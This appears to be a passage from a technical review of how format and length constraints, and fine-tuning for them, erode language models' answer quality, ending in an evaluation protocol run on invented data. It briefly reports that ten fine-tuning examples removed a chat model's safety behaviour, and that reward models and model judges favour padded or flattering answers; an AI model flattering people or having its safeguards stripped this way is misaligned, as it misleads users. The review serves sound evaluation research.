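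Verma had the same problem, but with free text. Qwen3-8B first scored only 27.2% because its reasoning mode was on and most answers ran out of tokens. With that mode off, it scored 90.9%. Tests that compare formats should report how many answers hit the token limit in each condition.

Truncation doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss, since none of its answers reached the token limit and extra tokens barely helped. The amount of content the form required did matter. In a separate run, Fan used a short form with only a reasoning field and an answer field, much like the one Lee and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini then scored 58.3%, against 59.0% in free text, and Haiku scored 90.3%, against 86.0%. Both papers find that JSON doesn't lower Haiku's score when the form is short.

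Fan also tried having the models reason first and then format their answers, which recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. But the JSON in that test had only three main fields, so the shorter form may explain much of the recovery. Lee and colleagues offer stronger evidence for this remedy because they kept the same format in both conditions.

The papers conflict on why the loss occurs. Olmo 3.1 32B solved 91.4% of MATH-500 in free text but lost 4.7 points when the prompt requested JSON, even though the form was short. GPT-4o-mini solved about 60% of Fan's problems and lost almost nothing with a similar form. If the loss depends on a model's spare capacity, accuracy is a poor measure of that capacity. Differences in earlier training could explain these results just as well, and Fan tested no open-weight models.

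They also disagree about whether the best closed models are affected. Fan cites the fall for Opus 4.7 and a second fall, of 4.0 points, for the same model on GPQA Diamond. Neither fall is statistically significant alone. Together they give p = 0.024, but Fan combined them only after seeing the results, and adding a third test raises p to 0.17.

The finding of no loss for Sonnet 4.6 is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the long-form test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% originally, while its scores with the shorter prompts stayed about the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service behind the model and keeps the earlier figure. Even if that is right, having to fill in the long form lowered Sonnet's score by about 30 points on the later version of the service.

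### Later models and less varied answers

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested more recent models on 2,160 planning tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group. The model had to decide whether to act, ask a question or propose relaxing a requirement. Detailed JSON instructions raised the share of correct decisions from 92.6% to 94.6% for GPT-6 Astra, from 85.7% to 90.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 92.1% to 95.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

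This result doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the JSON instructions also spelled out what each field had to contain, and some of the original prompts may already have asked for structured output. It does show that, on these tasks, clearer instructions helped more than enough to offset any harm from the format.

A format can also make answers less varied. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) describes a test with requests such as "Name a tree", which have many equally good answers. When the models had to reply in a data format, the average surprisal of their answers, a measure of how unusual they were, fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when considered individually, and the most distinctive models changed most. A driver who asks for ideas for a day out might get more predictable suggestions.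 A maths or science test wouldn't detect this loss because each question has only one right answer.

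## Training on a single output format

Asking for a format in the prompt affects only the answer to that prompt. Fine-tuning on answers that all have the same format changes the model's weights, so the format can also appear where nobody asked for it. For example, a car assistant trained only on garage booking forms might return a form when a passenger asks for a story.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that left about a third of its stories unfinished and told jokes without their punchlines, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" Its jokes were also more varied than the original model's, so a test of variety alone would have shown an improvement.

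### A model that answered "True" to everything

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) studied an early and extreme case of training on a single output format. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, on Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a task in which the model reads two sentences and answers "True" if the second follows from the first and "False" if it doesn't. They then tested the fine-tuned model on eight other tasks. Because mT5 was pretrained but not trained as a chat assistant, each test prompt included a worked example of the kind of answer to give.

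After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it answered "True" or "False" more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German.

| Task | Before | Standard fine-tuning | Two-stage fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the training task) | 47.65 | 92.06 | 92.78 |
| CB (similar to RTE) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |
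| WiC (does a word keep its meaning?) | 49.69 | 50.00 | 51.41 |
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| Web Questions | 9.70 | 0.05 | 11.07 |
| English to German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
| News summaries | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| How-to summaries | 4.59 | 0.00 | 4.84 |
| Average of the eight other tasks | 17.52 | 15.43 | 20.10 |

The first five rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the translation and summary rows give the overlap with a reference text. The average also includes translation into Romanian. Standard fine-tuning lowered the average by only 2.09 points, although scores on six of the eight tasks fell to almost zero. CB also takes "True" or "False" as answers, and its 27-point gain offset most of the losses in the average.

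A short calculation shows why the model learns the format so early. In supervised training, each example pushes a token's raw score up or down in proportion to

(1 if it is the correct token, otherwise 0) − its current probability

Suppose the model starts by giving "True" and "False" a probability of 0.01 each. An example with the answer "True" pushes "True" up by 0.99 and "False" down by 0.01, and an example with the answer "False" does the reverse. Over equal numbers of both, the average push on each word is 0.49 upward, regardless of the sentences' content. Once the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, these pushes cancel, and the model can improve only by learning which sentences go with which answer.

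Wang and colleagues checked this by shuffling the RTE labels, which keeps the format but removes any link between the sentences and the answers. At the start of training, the shuffled and real data pushed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 steps, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2.

This still doesn't explain why a trivia question should trigger the format. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, suggest a reason, using a small mathematical model of how networks store facts. All prompts look partly alike inside a network, so a weight change made for one prompt also affects the others. If α measures how much they have in common, then roughly

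shift on an unrelated prompt = α × average push from the training examples

Training answers drawn from the whole vocabulary change the model in different directions, so their effects largely cancel, while the effects of answers drawn from only one part of it add up. Palit and colleagues studied new facts, not formats, but a training set with only two possible answers is an extreme case of drawing answers from one part of the vocabulary.

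Training on free text may do less harm than training on labels. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) found that models trained to choose labels scored an average of 61.4% lower on writing tasks, while the scores of models trained to write summaries or questions changed by only 0.3% on label tasks. However, the untuned models had scored at chance on the label tasks, so their scores had little room to fall.

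### Putting the format in a removable prompt

The two-stage method of Wang and colleagues is meant to keep the format out of the model's weights. The first stage freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, which is 100 vectors that go in front of the input like extra words. The second stage freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with it attached. By then the prompt already makes the model answer "True" or "False", so the weights need little change to produce that format. The developer keeps the soft prompt for true-or-false questions and removes it for everything else.

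As the table shows, two-stage fine-tuning preserved the TriviaQA score without lowering the RTE score. The summaries also improved slightly. For a news article reporting that Lewis Hamilton had won the Italian Grand Prix, the original model's summary named the British Grand Prix, the standard fine-tuned model wrote "True", and the two-stage model named the right race.

The order of the stages seems essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the weights together, the TriviaQA score was 0.75%. With a fixed random prompt, it was 0.83%. Adding a worked example to every training prompt, without a soft prompt, left it at 0.03%.

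The method worked less well when the training task was translation from English into French. It raised the German score from 3.97 to 15.52, presumably because translation skills carry over between languages, but the score for news summaries fell from 6.41 to 1.49. A low-rank adapter absorbed less of the format than the soft prompt did, and TriviaQA accuracy was about 5% instead of 13.63%. The damage also depended on the model. Standard training on French lowered the TriviaQA score of another model, PaLM 8B, only from 44.69% to 37.09%, and with the two-stage method the score was 42.11%.

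### Lost, hidden or overfitted

A TriviaQA score near zero could mean that training erased the facts, or that the facts are still in the weights but the learned format keeps the model from stating them. The model could also have overfitted, meaning that it memorised its training examples and got worse at new examples of the same task. More than one of these can happen at once, but each would lead to different test results.

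| Cause | New examples of the trained task | Old task | Old task after brief retraining on other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Hidden knowledge | Good | Poor | Good |
| Overfitting | Getting worse | Varies | Varies |

Overfitting can't explain the TriviaQA result, because the model scored 92.06% on RTE questions outside its training set. The easiest way to check for hidden knowledge is to put a few examples of the old task in the prompt. If the old answers come back, the knowledge was still there, but a failure to recover them is inconclusive because the learned habit may be stronger than the examples. The TriviaQA prompts already contained one example, and with four the score was still 0.11%. After the French training, going from one example to four raised the score from 0.03% to 3.15%, compared with 19.02% before training.

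Brief retraining is a stronger test of whether a model has kept its knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people, then trained it to answer questions about them. When they began training it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained it on the questions about half of the old people and tested it on the questions about the other half. It answered nearly all of these correctly, and 96% when they ran the same test at the end of training on the new people. Because the people's details were unrelated, retraining on one half could not have taught the model about the other, so it must have kept those facts.

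They also found that ten training examples lowered the safety score of Llama 2 7B Chat from 100% to 0%, and that ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This result is harder to interpret because the score measures only how often the model resists harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also score well.

Palit and colleagues taught OLMo 2 1B new facts until it could no longer recall many old ones. They then restored most of the old facts without retraining, by removing the largest single direction of change from each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts were about invented people, much of the old knowledge also came back as training continued, but when they were about real products, only the edit brought it back. In both cases the model also lost some facts gradually, and the edit didn't restore those.

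A test can also avoid the learned format by not requiring the model to write anything. *InstructReplay* reports that training on short factual answers lowered scores on four tests with written answers by an average of 35 points. The score on MMLU, calculated by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, fell by only 0.4 points. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the share of answers that the scoring program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%, so much of the loss on those puzzles came from the form of the answers. But MMLU mainly tests knowledge, while the other tests cover maths, reasoning, code and following instructions. Scoring the same questions both ways would give better evidence of whether those skills survived.

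A model can also know something but be able to use it in only some formats. For example, gpt-5.4-nano failed on maths problems when it had to answer in XML, though it could solve them in free text. A driver gets a bad answer whether the model has lost the knowledge or just can't use it in the required format, but a developer can fix the second problem much more easily.

A model can also lose flexibility without overfitting. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained Llama 3.2 11B on a game in which the player uses four cards to write an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in one of the tests. The model had learned the answer format by the 50th checkpoint, and accuracy under the changed rule rose until about the 140th. It then fell, even though the model kept improving on new hands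 under the original rule, so the usual test for overfitting would not have detected the decline.

### Supervised and reinforcement training

Reinforcement learning often damages a model's other abilities less than supervised training does. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on checkable constraints, using answers from a larger Llama model for the supervised training.

| Model and training | Gain on constraints | Average loss on other tasks |
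|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement | 17.0 | 0.2 |

The reinforcement runs learned about seven points less, which may explain a little of the difference. However, gentler supervised training doesn't easily achieve the same result. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller learning rate, so that each step changed the weights less, models trained on their own answers forgot less but didn't learn the task as well, even with more epochs. The model also mattered, since Llama lost five times as much as Qwen with supervised training.

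*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how learning a style could by itself cause wrong answers. There are many correct ways to answer "What is 2 + 2?", such as "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". Supervised training makes the model more likely to use the wording in the training answers, while a reward for correctness gives all of these the same score.

Suppose a model has three ways of saying yes and three ways of saying no, and always picks the one with the highest score. Before fine-tuning, on a question whose correct answer is no, each "no" scores 1.3 and each "yes" scores 1.0. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to strongly prefer one wording of "yes", which raises that wording's score by 0.8 and lowers the other two by 0.4 each. The average score for "yes" is still 1.0, but the preferred wording now scores 1.8, so the model answers yes. This can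 happen even if every training answer was correct.

Liang and colleagues proved that supervised training causes such errors in a simple model that answers with a single token, while reinforcement learning causes none under the same idealised conditions. The errors also disappear if the supervised training continues long enough with small steps. The proof shows that style can cause this kind of harm, but not how much of the forgetting in real language models comes from style.

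Reinforcement learning can also repair some of the damage from supervised training, though perhaps not the damage that matters most for constraints. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on worked reasoning and then used reinforcement learning on maths problems.

| Test | Best supervised checkpoint | End of supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tests outside maths | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |
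| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |

The average nearly recovered, but the score on IFEval, one of the six tests, hardly changed. This is probably because the reward was for solving maths problems, which did little to encourage the model to follow instructions about form. The first column may make the losses look slightly too large, because Jin and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best results on these tests, and some of its lead could be luck.

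None of this makes reinforcement learning safe for answer quality, as the loss that Pyatkin and colleagues measured on plain prompts shows.

### Do low-rank adapters protect the model?

Low-rank adapters, which change a model in fewer ways than full training does, caused less forgetting in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026). BERT, a small older model, learned several classification tasks in a row. Full training lowered its scores on the earlier tasks by 19.9 points on average, while adapters lowered them by 0.6. The fully trained model still had higher final accuracy across the tasks, 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had learned them better.

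*InstructReplay* reports the same trade-off in chat models. Full training raised their scores on new facts by 15.23 points and lowered their scores on general tests by 28.07, a loss of 1.8 points for each point gained. Adapters raised scores on new facts by 5.11 points and lowered general scores by 13.67, a loss of 2.7 for each point gained, which makes them the worse choice by that measure.

Adapters may forget as much as full training when they learn as much. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, matched for how much the model learned. On medical questions, the fully trained model learned 191 new answers and forgot 264 old ones, while the model with adapters learned 193 and forgot 286. On MMLU, both models learned 168 new answers, and the fully trained model forgot 188 old ones while the model with adapters forgot 176.

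Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that earlier studies favoured adapters because those studies tested only one learning rate for each method. Liu and colleagues tried many learning rates on GPT-2 and made a similar comparison on Llama 2 7B. For every adapter run on GPT-2, they found a full-training run that learned at least as much and forgot less, provided that full training used the same optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) as pretraining. But a developer may not know which optimiser that was, and full training needs much more memory.

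The type of adapter also affects how much the model forgets. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six methods in twelve settings, and the standard low-rank adapter caused the least forgetting in nine of the settings. PiSSA, a variant with different starting values, caused the most forgetting in all 39 maths and coding comparisons that used the same model, adapter size and learning rate for every method.

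*GeRe* (2025) reports more encouraging results for very small adapters. Several methods kept MMLU scores close to the original model's after training only 0.042% of the weights on 15 tasks in sequence. But MMLU can fail to detect worse answers, since scores also barely changed in the models that *InstructReplay* found had stopped writing full answers.

### Mixing in other answers

If uniform answers cause the problem, adding different ones to the training data should help. Wang and colleagues got a large effect by mixing just two tasks. mT5's TriviaQA score fell from 17.58% to 0.15% after standard training on RTE alone, and to 0.03% after training on French translation alone. After training on both together, it fell only to 15.76%. But the mixed training still cut the news summary score from 6.41 to 0.44 and the German translation score from 3.97 to 0.88.

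*InstructReplay* mixes general answers into the training data. Before training, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions, and these answers are saved. Every training step then uses equal numbers of new facts and saved answers. A KL penalty on the saved answers keeps the model close to the original. This cut the average drop in general test scores from 28.07 points to 2.44, while the models learned slightly more new facts than with standard training (15.49 points against 15.23).

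The choice of saved text made a large difference. Applying the same penalty to the short factual answers hardly helped, and the IFEval score still fell by 43.3 points. Applying it to text the original model wrote without any instruction reduced the fall to 14.2 points, and using that model's answers to instructions reduced the fall to about 3 points.

Using the model's own answers also helped, as in several of the length experiments. In a simpler version of the method that trained on the saved words alone, scores on general tests fell by an average of 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 points with the original dataset's answers to the same instructions.

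The saved instructions covered instruction-following, academic questions, maths, code and translation, which are close to the skills the general tests measured, so the method may protect other kinds of answers less well. A carmaker using it would therefore want the saved instructions to cover what drivers ask for besides garage bookings, such as bedtime stories and answers to warranty questions.

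## Human grading, and how to show that nothing was lost

The most direct way to measure collateral loss is to have people compare the tuned model's answers with the base policy's, but researchers who train models for length or format have rarely done this. People have graded constrained answers in several studies, mostly to compare two ways of running one model or to choose a model judge.

### What people have graded

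Wang, Duan and colleagues (*PositionID*, 2024) had GPT-4 write a running number after every word, which cut its average error from the requested length from 8.7 words to 4.8. Three graduate students then compared 300 of these answers with stored answers from existing datasets, judging coherence, correctness, completeness and interest together. GPT-4's answer won the majority vote 138 times (46.0%). Wang and colleagues concluded that the method "does not significantly influence the quality" of the answers.

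That comparison can't show how the numbering affected quality, because the students never graded GPT-4's ordinary answers. If those answers would have beaten the stored ones 60% of the time, the numbering lowered the win rate by 14 points. If they would have won only 40% of the time, the numbering raised it. The researchers also fine-tuned two small chat models on numbered text, but they measured the quality of those models' answers only by ROUGE-L, which went from 20.0 to 19.8 for Yi-6B-Chat and from 19.85 to 22.13 for Mistral 7B.

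Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, came closer to the comparison a developer needs. They studied how Llama 2 13B represents length, and shortened or lengthened its summaries by multiplying a few of its internal values. Eighty crowd workers scored 100 summaries per setting from 1 to 5 for conciseness and informativeness. One setting used the original model and another used a version fine-tuned to write summaries of a stated length.

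Without any multiplying, the original model scored 3.70 for informativeness and the fine-tuned one 3.31. The drop may not be a real loss, because Moon and colleagues ran the two settings separately and warn that the scales may differ. The graders also scored the dataset's own summaries, which received 3.68 in the first setting and 3.28 in the second, so the model was 0.02 ahead of them before fine-tuning and 0.03 ahead afterwards. This is mildly reassuring, but such close scores may also mean that the graders could hardly tell the summaries apart.

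Xiao and colleagues used their five graduate students' verdicts on 50 pairs of summaries to choose between two model judges. Both summaries in a pair came from untuned models, one with a running count and one without, and the students didn't know which was which. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the students on relevance 78% of the time and GPT-4.1 68%, a difference of five pairs. GPT-4.1 was slightly ahead on coherence. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the fine-tuned models' answers without further human checks.

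Two newer human studies tested methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) tested a method that adjusts a model's activations while it writes. Ten trained graders rated shuffled, unlabelled answers to 50 IFEval prompts. They judged that the adjusted model completed the requested task more often than the ordinary one and wrote about as well. *SyRuP* (2026) reports that 20 volunteers preferred its method's answers in 69.6% of the votes that weren't ties. However, a model judge had already favoured the method in all 40 pairs, so the figure doesn't measure how often people would prefer it in general.

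### A tuned model against a shortened original

The best human-graded comparison of a tuned model with its starting point comes from a study of empathy. In *EmPO*, Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024) trained Zephyr 7B on short human conversations about feelings. The human replies averaged 65 characters, and the model's replies shrank from 152 to 63, although the researchers weren't trying to shorten them.

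Graders with a background in psychology or social work then rated replies to 135 conversations on four scales from 0 to 100. Three people rated each reply. The original model scored clearly higher, but its replies were more than twice as long. Sotolar and colleagues had therefore also included the original model with an instruction to be brief and a cap on tokens, and these replies averaged 75 characters. Any test of a model trained to be brief needs a shortened original like this one for comparison.

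The table gives the original model's lead over the tuned one in standard deviations. A negative number means that the tuned model was ahead.

| Scale | Original, 152 characters | Original, 75 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the emotion | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Suits the situation | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Sounds natural | 0.17 | −0.16 |
| Makes the grader want to continue | 0.30 | −0.17 |

The signs in the last column are reversed from the published table, where they contradict the other rows and the written results. Read this way, the table shows that most of the original model's advantage came from length, and that the remaining loss is in how well the reply suits the situation. The token cap may have cut off some of the shortened replies, which would make the tuned model look better than it is. Most of the differences in the study are no longer significant after correcting for the number of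 tests.

### How length and layout sway graders

Long answers look thorough, and often are, but how strongly people prefer them varies a lot between tasks. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses a large collection of human choices in which the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger effect in summaries, where correcting for length removed more than half of one model's lead.

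*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as padding, list layout, jargon or flattery, to separate length from content. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), whereas a reward model trained on human choices tended to score them higher (+0.36). Model judges picked the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, and people picked it about half the time. People seem to prefer long answers largely for their extra content, but models trained on people's choices learn to favor length itself.

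Layout is different, because people also prefer lists. In the human choices used to train those reward models, when only one of the two answers had a list, people picked it 65.5% of the time. A model trained to write bullet points could therefore gain votes without becoming more useful, and one trained to write plain speech for a car could lose votes.

### Keeping appearance out of the result

The simplest precautions are to hide which model wrote each answer and to randomise the order of the answers. Order can also affect model judges, so Lee and colleagues showed their judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If every tuned answer is short, graders will soon recognise the tuned model even without its name, so the tester should mix in some short answers from the base policy.

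A regression can estimate how much of a preference came from length. Lee and colleagues had people compare summaries from a model before and after reinforcement learning, then fitted

P(new summary preferred) = logistic(a + b × length of new summary / length of old summary)

and read off the prediction for a ratio of 1. The new summaries averaged 164 characters and the old ones 132. People preferred the new ones 71% of the time, and the estimate for equal lengths was 59%. For helpful conversation, the same correction only moved the figure from 63% to 61%. As with the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, the regression counts any useful content in the extra words as bias.

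Matching answers by length avoids that estimate. *SyRuP* kept only pairs in which the longer answer had at most 1.55 times as many words as the shorter. But if a tuned model nearly always writes less than its base policy, few pairs will remain, and those may come from easy questions that need only a short answer. Getting the base policy to write short answers, as in the empathy study, keeps all the questions in the test.

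Asking separate questions about correctness and completeness also helps, because an overall preference can hide a dangerous fault. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preferred medical answers were longer than the rejected ones but tended to get worse ratings on the measures most relevant to patients' safety. Separate scores have drawbacks, though. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, then gave the answers to practising lawyers. When the lawyers compared two answers directly, their rankings matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers against detailed checklists, the scores matched it only 54.2% of the time, and the work took more than twice as long.

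A tester can get most of both benefits by showing graders the two answers side by side and asking which is better overall, which is more correct and which is more complete. Xiao and colleagues used this kind of comparison and let graders answer "equal".

### Do the graders agree?

Suppose that two graders each judge 100 pairs, choosing either the tuned model's answer or the base policy's.

| | B chooses tuned | B chooses base |
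|---|---|---|
| A chooses tuned | 40 | 15 |
| A chooses base | 15 | 30 |

They agree on 70 pairs. Some of that is luck, because each of them chooses the tuned model 55% of the time. Two people who did so at random would agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. Testers should publish the raw table along with kappa.

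Kendall's W needs similar care. Lee and colleagues had three people rank each set of answers and report a W of 0.6 to 0.7, which they call reasonable. W runs from 0 to 1, but three people ranking at random would average 0.33. With three people, the average rank correlation between pairs of raters is (3W − 1) / 2, which is 0.40 to 0.55 here.

Disagreement makes a loss harder to see. Let w be the share of prompts on which the tuned model's answer is truly better, and let a be the probability that a verdict picks the better answer. Then

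observed win rate = 0.5 + (2a − 1) × (w − 0.5)

If two graders make independent mistakes and agree 70% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. A true win rate of 40% would then show up as about 43.7% with one grader per pair. A majority vote of three such graders would be right about 91% of the time, and the measured win rate would be about 41.8%. Graders who guessed would produce a win rate near 50% whatever the true rate was, and a careless tester could report that as proof that nothing had changed.

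High agreement isn't enough either. If all the graders favour long answers, they'll agree with one another and be wrong together.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't "no difference"

An ordinary significance test gives the probability of a result at least as uneven as the one observed if the two models were equally good. When that probability is above 5%, researchers report no significant difference. The models may be equally good, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

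The 95% interval shows which. For a win rate near 50% over n comparisons, it extends about

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

on either side. With 50 comparisons that is 14 points, so a perfect tie of 25 to 25 is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 36% to 64%. With 300 it is about 6 points. GPT-4's 138 wins out of 300 in the test by Wang and colleagues give an interval from 40.4% to 51.6%, which includes an even split and also a clear loss.

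Lee and colleagues call two models "equally preferred" when the win rate doesn't differ significantly from 50%. Under that definition, grading fewer answers makes two models more likely to count as equal. Sotolar and colleagues likewise conclude that their empathetic model kept its general abilities because McNemar's test showed no significant change. The model's average on a set of six harder tests fell from 27.6% to 26.6%. Scores varied by less than 0.1 points across four training runs, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the fall, though the questions may have been too few to establish it.

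### How many comparisons are enough

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that nothing was lost. The tester first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will tolerate, and then has to show that the true loss is smaller. Suppose a carmaker will accept any win rate above 45%. That is already a generous margin, because at 45% the tuned model loses ten more comparisons in every hundred than it wins.

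The tuned model passes if the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is above 45%. The number of independent comparisons needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 619

In the sample-size formula, the 1.645 means that a model whose true win rate is only 45% has at most a one in twenty chance of passing. The 0.842 gives a model that truly matches its base policy an 80% chance of passing. The 0.05 is the difference between 50% and 45%. With 619 comparisons, the tuned model has to win a little over 48.3% of them to pass.

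The distance has a large effect because the formula squares it. A limit of 47.5% would require about 2,500 comparisons. If the tuned model is slightly worse, with a true win rate of 48%, the carmaker needs about 1,700 comparisons to have the same chance of showing that the rate is above 45%.

A carmaker who wants to test both plain and constrained prompts also needs more comparisons. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests has only a 64% chance of passing both. Raising each chance to 90% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which requires 857 comparisons per test and gives an 81% chance of passing both.

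Extra votes on the same pair don't count as new comparisons. The 400 votes in *SyRuP* covered 40 pairs, with ten votes on each. If votes on one pair have a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about

400 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 108

independent votes. More votes make the verdict on each pair more accurate, but only more prompts can show how the model does on other requests.

### Damaging answers on purpose

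Unlike an ordinary test, a non-inferiority test is easier to pass with a poor measure. If a similarity score ignores wrong numbers, two models will score the same no matter how many numbers one of them gets wrong. The tester therefore has to show that the measure would have detected a loss in quality.

One way to check whether a measure can detect lost quality is to damage copies of good answers from the base policy, then score both versions. In the reply about the engine lamp, the tester could change "stop if it flashes" to "carry on if it flashes", or delete the warning. If a measure gives the intact and damaged answers similar scores, then finding no difference with it after fine-tuning is very weak evidence that nothing was lost.

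The damage should resemble what training might do, including dropped details, vague filler, repetition and false facts. The test should also include a harmless change, such as a faithful rewording, which a good measure would score at about 50%. Damage of known severity can also help set the margin. If graders hardly mind one missing detail but strongly object to a missing warning, the carmaker can choose a margin that allows the missing detail but not the missing warning.

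The lawyers recovered the intended order of quality in only two thirds of direct comparisons, so an answer that a model wrote to be worse may not be worse. Adding a single false number to one of two copies of an answer is a cleaner test, because nobody disputes which copy is better. But a false number is also easier to spot than a general decline in quality, so a measure that detects it could still miss subtler losses.

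### A full protocol

A developer who wants to claim that training for a constraint did no harm could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the margin, the number of comparisons and the rule for passing before looking at any answers.
2. Collect requests from outside the training set, including kinds of request that the training never covered. Have the base policy and the tuned model answer each one as a plain prompt and as a constrained prompt. Record constraint satisfaction and length in all four cells.
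3. Add plain questions whose answers a program can check. Zhang and colleagues, for example, included school maths problems when they checked whether length training had harmed general abilities.
4. Damage some of the base policy's answers and find out which measures notice. Repair or drop the ones that don't.
5. Use SemScore to find the plain prompts on which the two models' answers differ most, and read those answers.
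6. Have people compare the tuned model with the base policy on plain prompts and again on constrained prompts. Hide the models' names, randomise the order and ask about correctness and completeness separately.
7. Give a model judge the same pairs. Rely on it for later versions only if it reproduces the people's win rate as well as their individual choices.

Length belongs in the second step because it is easy to measure and can warn of failure. *InstructReplay* looked at questions that the original models had answered correctly, and found that a tuned model was more likely to fail when its answer departed from the original, most often by being shorter.

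For the constrained comparison, the tester should resample each model until an answer passes the constraint check, and separately report how often each model's first attempt passes. Otherwise the base policy can score higher with answers that violate the constraint. The base policy's passing answers also show what it could already produce within the limit, so they are close to what an ideal tuned model would write.

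The judge's prompt should also separate compliance with the constraint from quality. *LIFEBench* (2025) tells its judge to ignore whether an answer has the right length and to score its relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity and depth.

### One run on invented data

Suppose the carmaker has tuned its assistant to speak for eight seconds on request. It sets the limit at a 45% win rate and collects 860 new requests. The figures that follow are invented.

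It first damages 100 answers in each of four ways. The table shows how often each measure preferred the intact answer.

| Damage | SemScore | Model judge | Majority of three graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number changed | 57% | 88% | 71% |
| Instruction reversed | 64% | 95% | 94% |
| Warning removed | 73% | 82% | 86% |
| Padding added | 70% | 41% | 66% |

SemScore is too weak to decide anything here, so the carmaker uses it only to choose which answers to read. The graders missed many wrong numbers because they didn't know the right tyre pressures. After the carmaker gave them the manual, they chose the intact answer over a newly damaged one 93% of the time. The model judge rates padded answers higher, so it may be unreliable for testing short ones.

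On first attempts, the base policy stays within eight seconds 31% of the time and the tuned model 93%. The tuned model also gives shorter answers to plain prompts, averaging 84 words, down from 112. In several of the least similar pairs, the tuned model answered a warranty question in one sentence.

For 48 requests the base policy fails to produce an eight-second answer in twenty attempts, which leaves 812 pairs for the constrained comparison. The people's verdicts are:

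| Comparison | Tuned model's wins | Win rate | One-sided lower limit | Above 45%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 424 of 860 | 49.3% | 46.5% | Yes |
| Constrained prompts | 384 of 812 | 47.3% | 44.4% | No |

The carmaker also asks both models 1,000 plain questions with checkable answers and will tolerate a three-point loss in accuracy. Accuracy falls from 81.0% to 79.8%. The base policy alone is right on 60 questions and the tuned model alone on 48, so the standard error of the difference is about √108 / 1,000, or 1.04 points. The loss could be as large as 1.2 + 1.645 × 1.04 = 2.9 points, just under the three-point limit.

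The ordinary 95% interval for the constrained result runs from 43.9% to 50.7%, so by the conventional test there is no significant difference. But the model hasn't passed under the rule that the carmaker set in advance. This doesn't prove that the loss is unacceptable, since a true win rate of 47% or 48% would often give the same result.

The separate questions about errors and omissions help explain this. The graders found factual errors in 6% of each model's eight-second answers, but found something important missing from 19% of the tuned model's and 11% of the base policy's. Most omissions were warnings such as "stop if it flashes".

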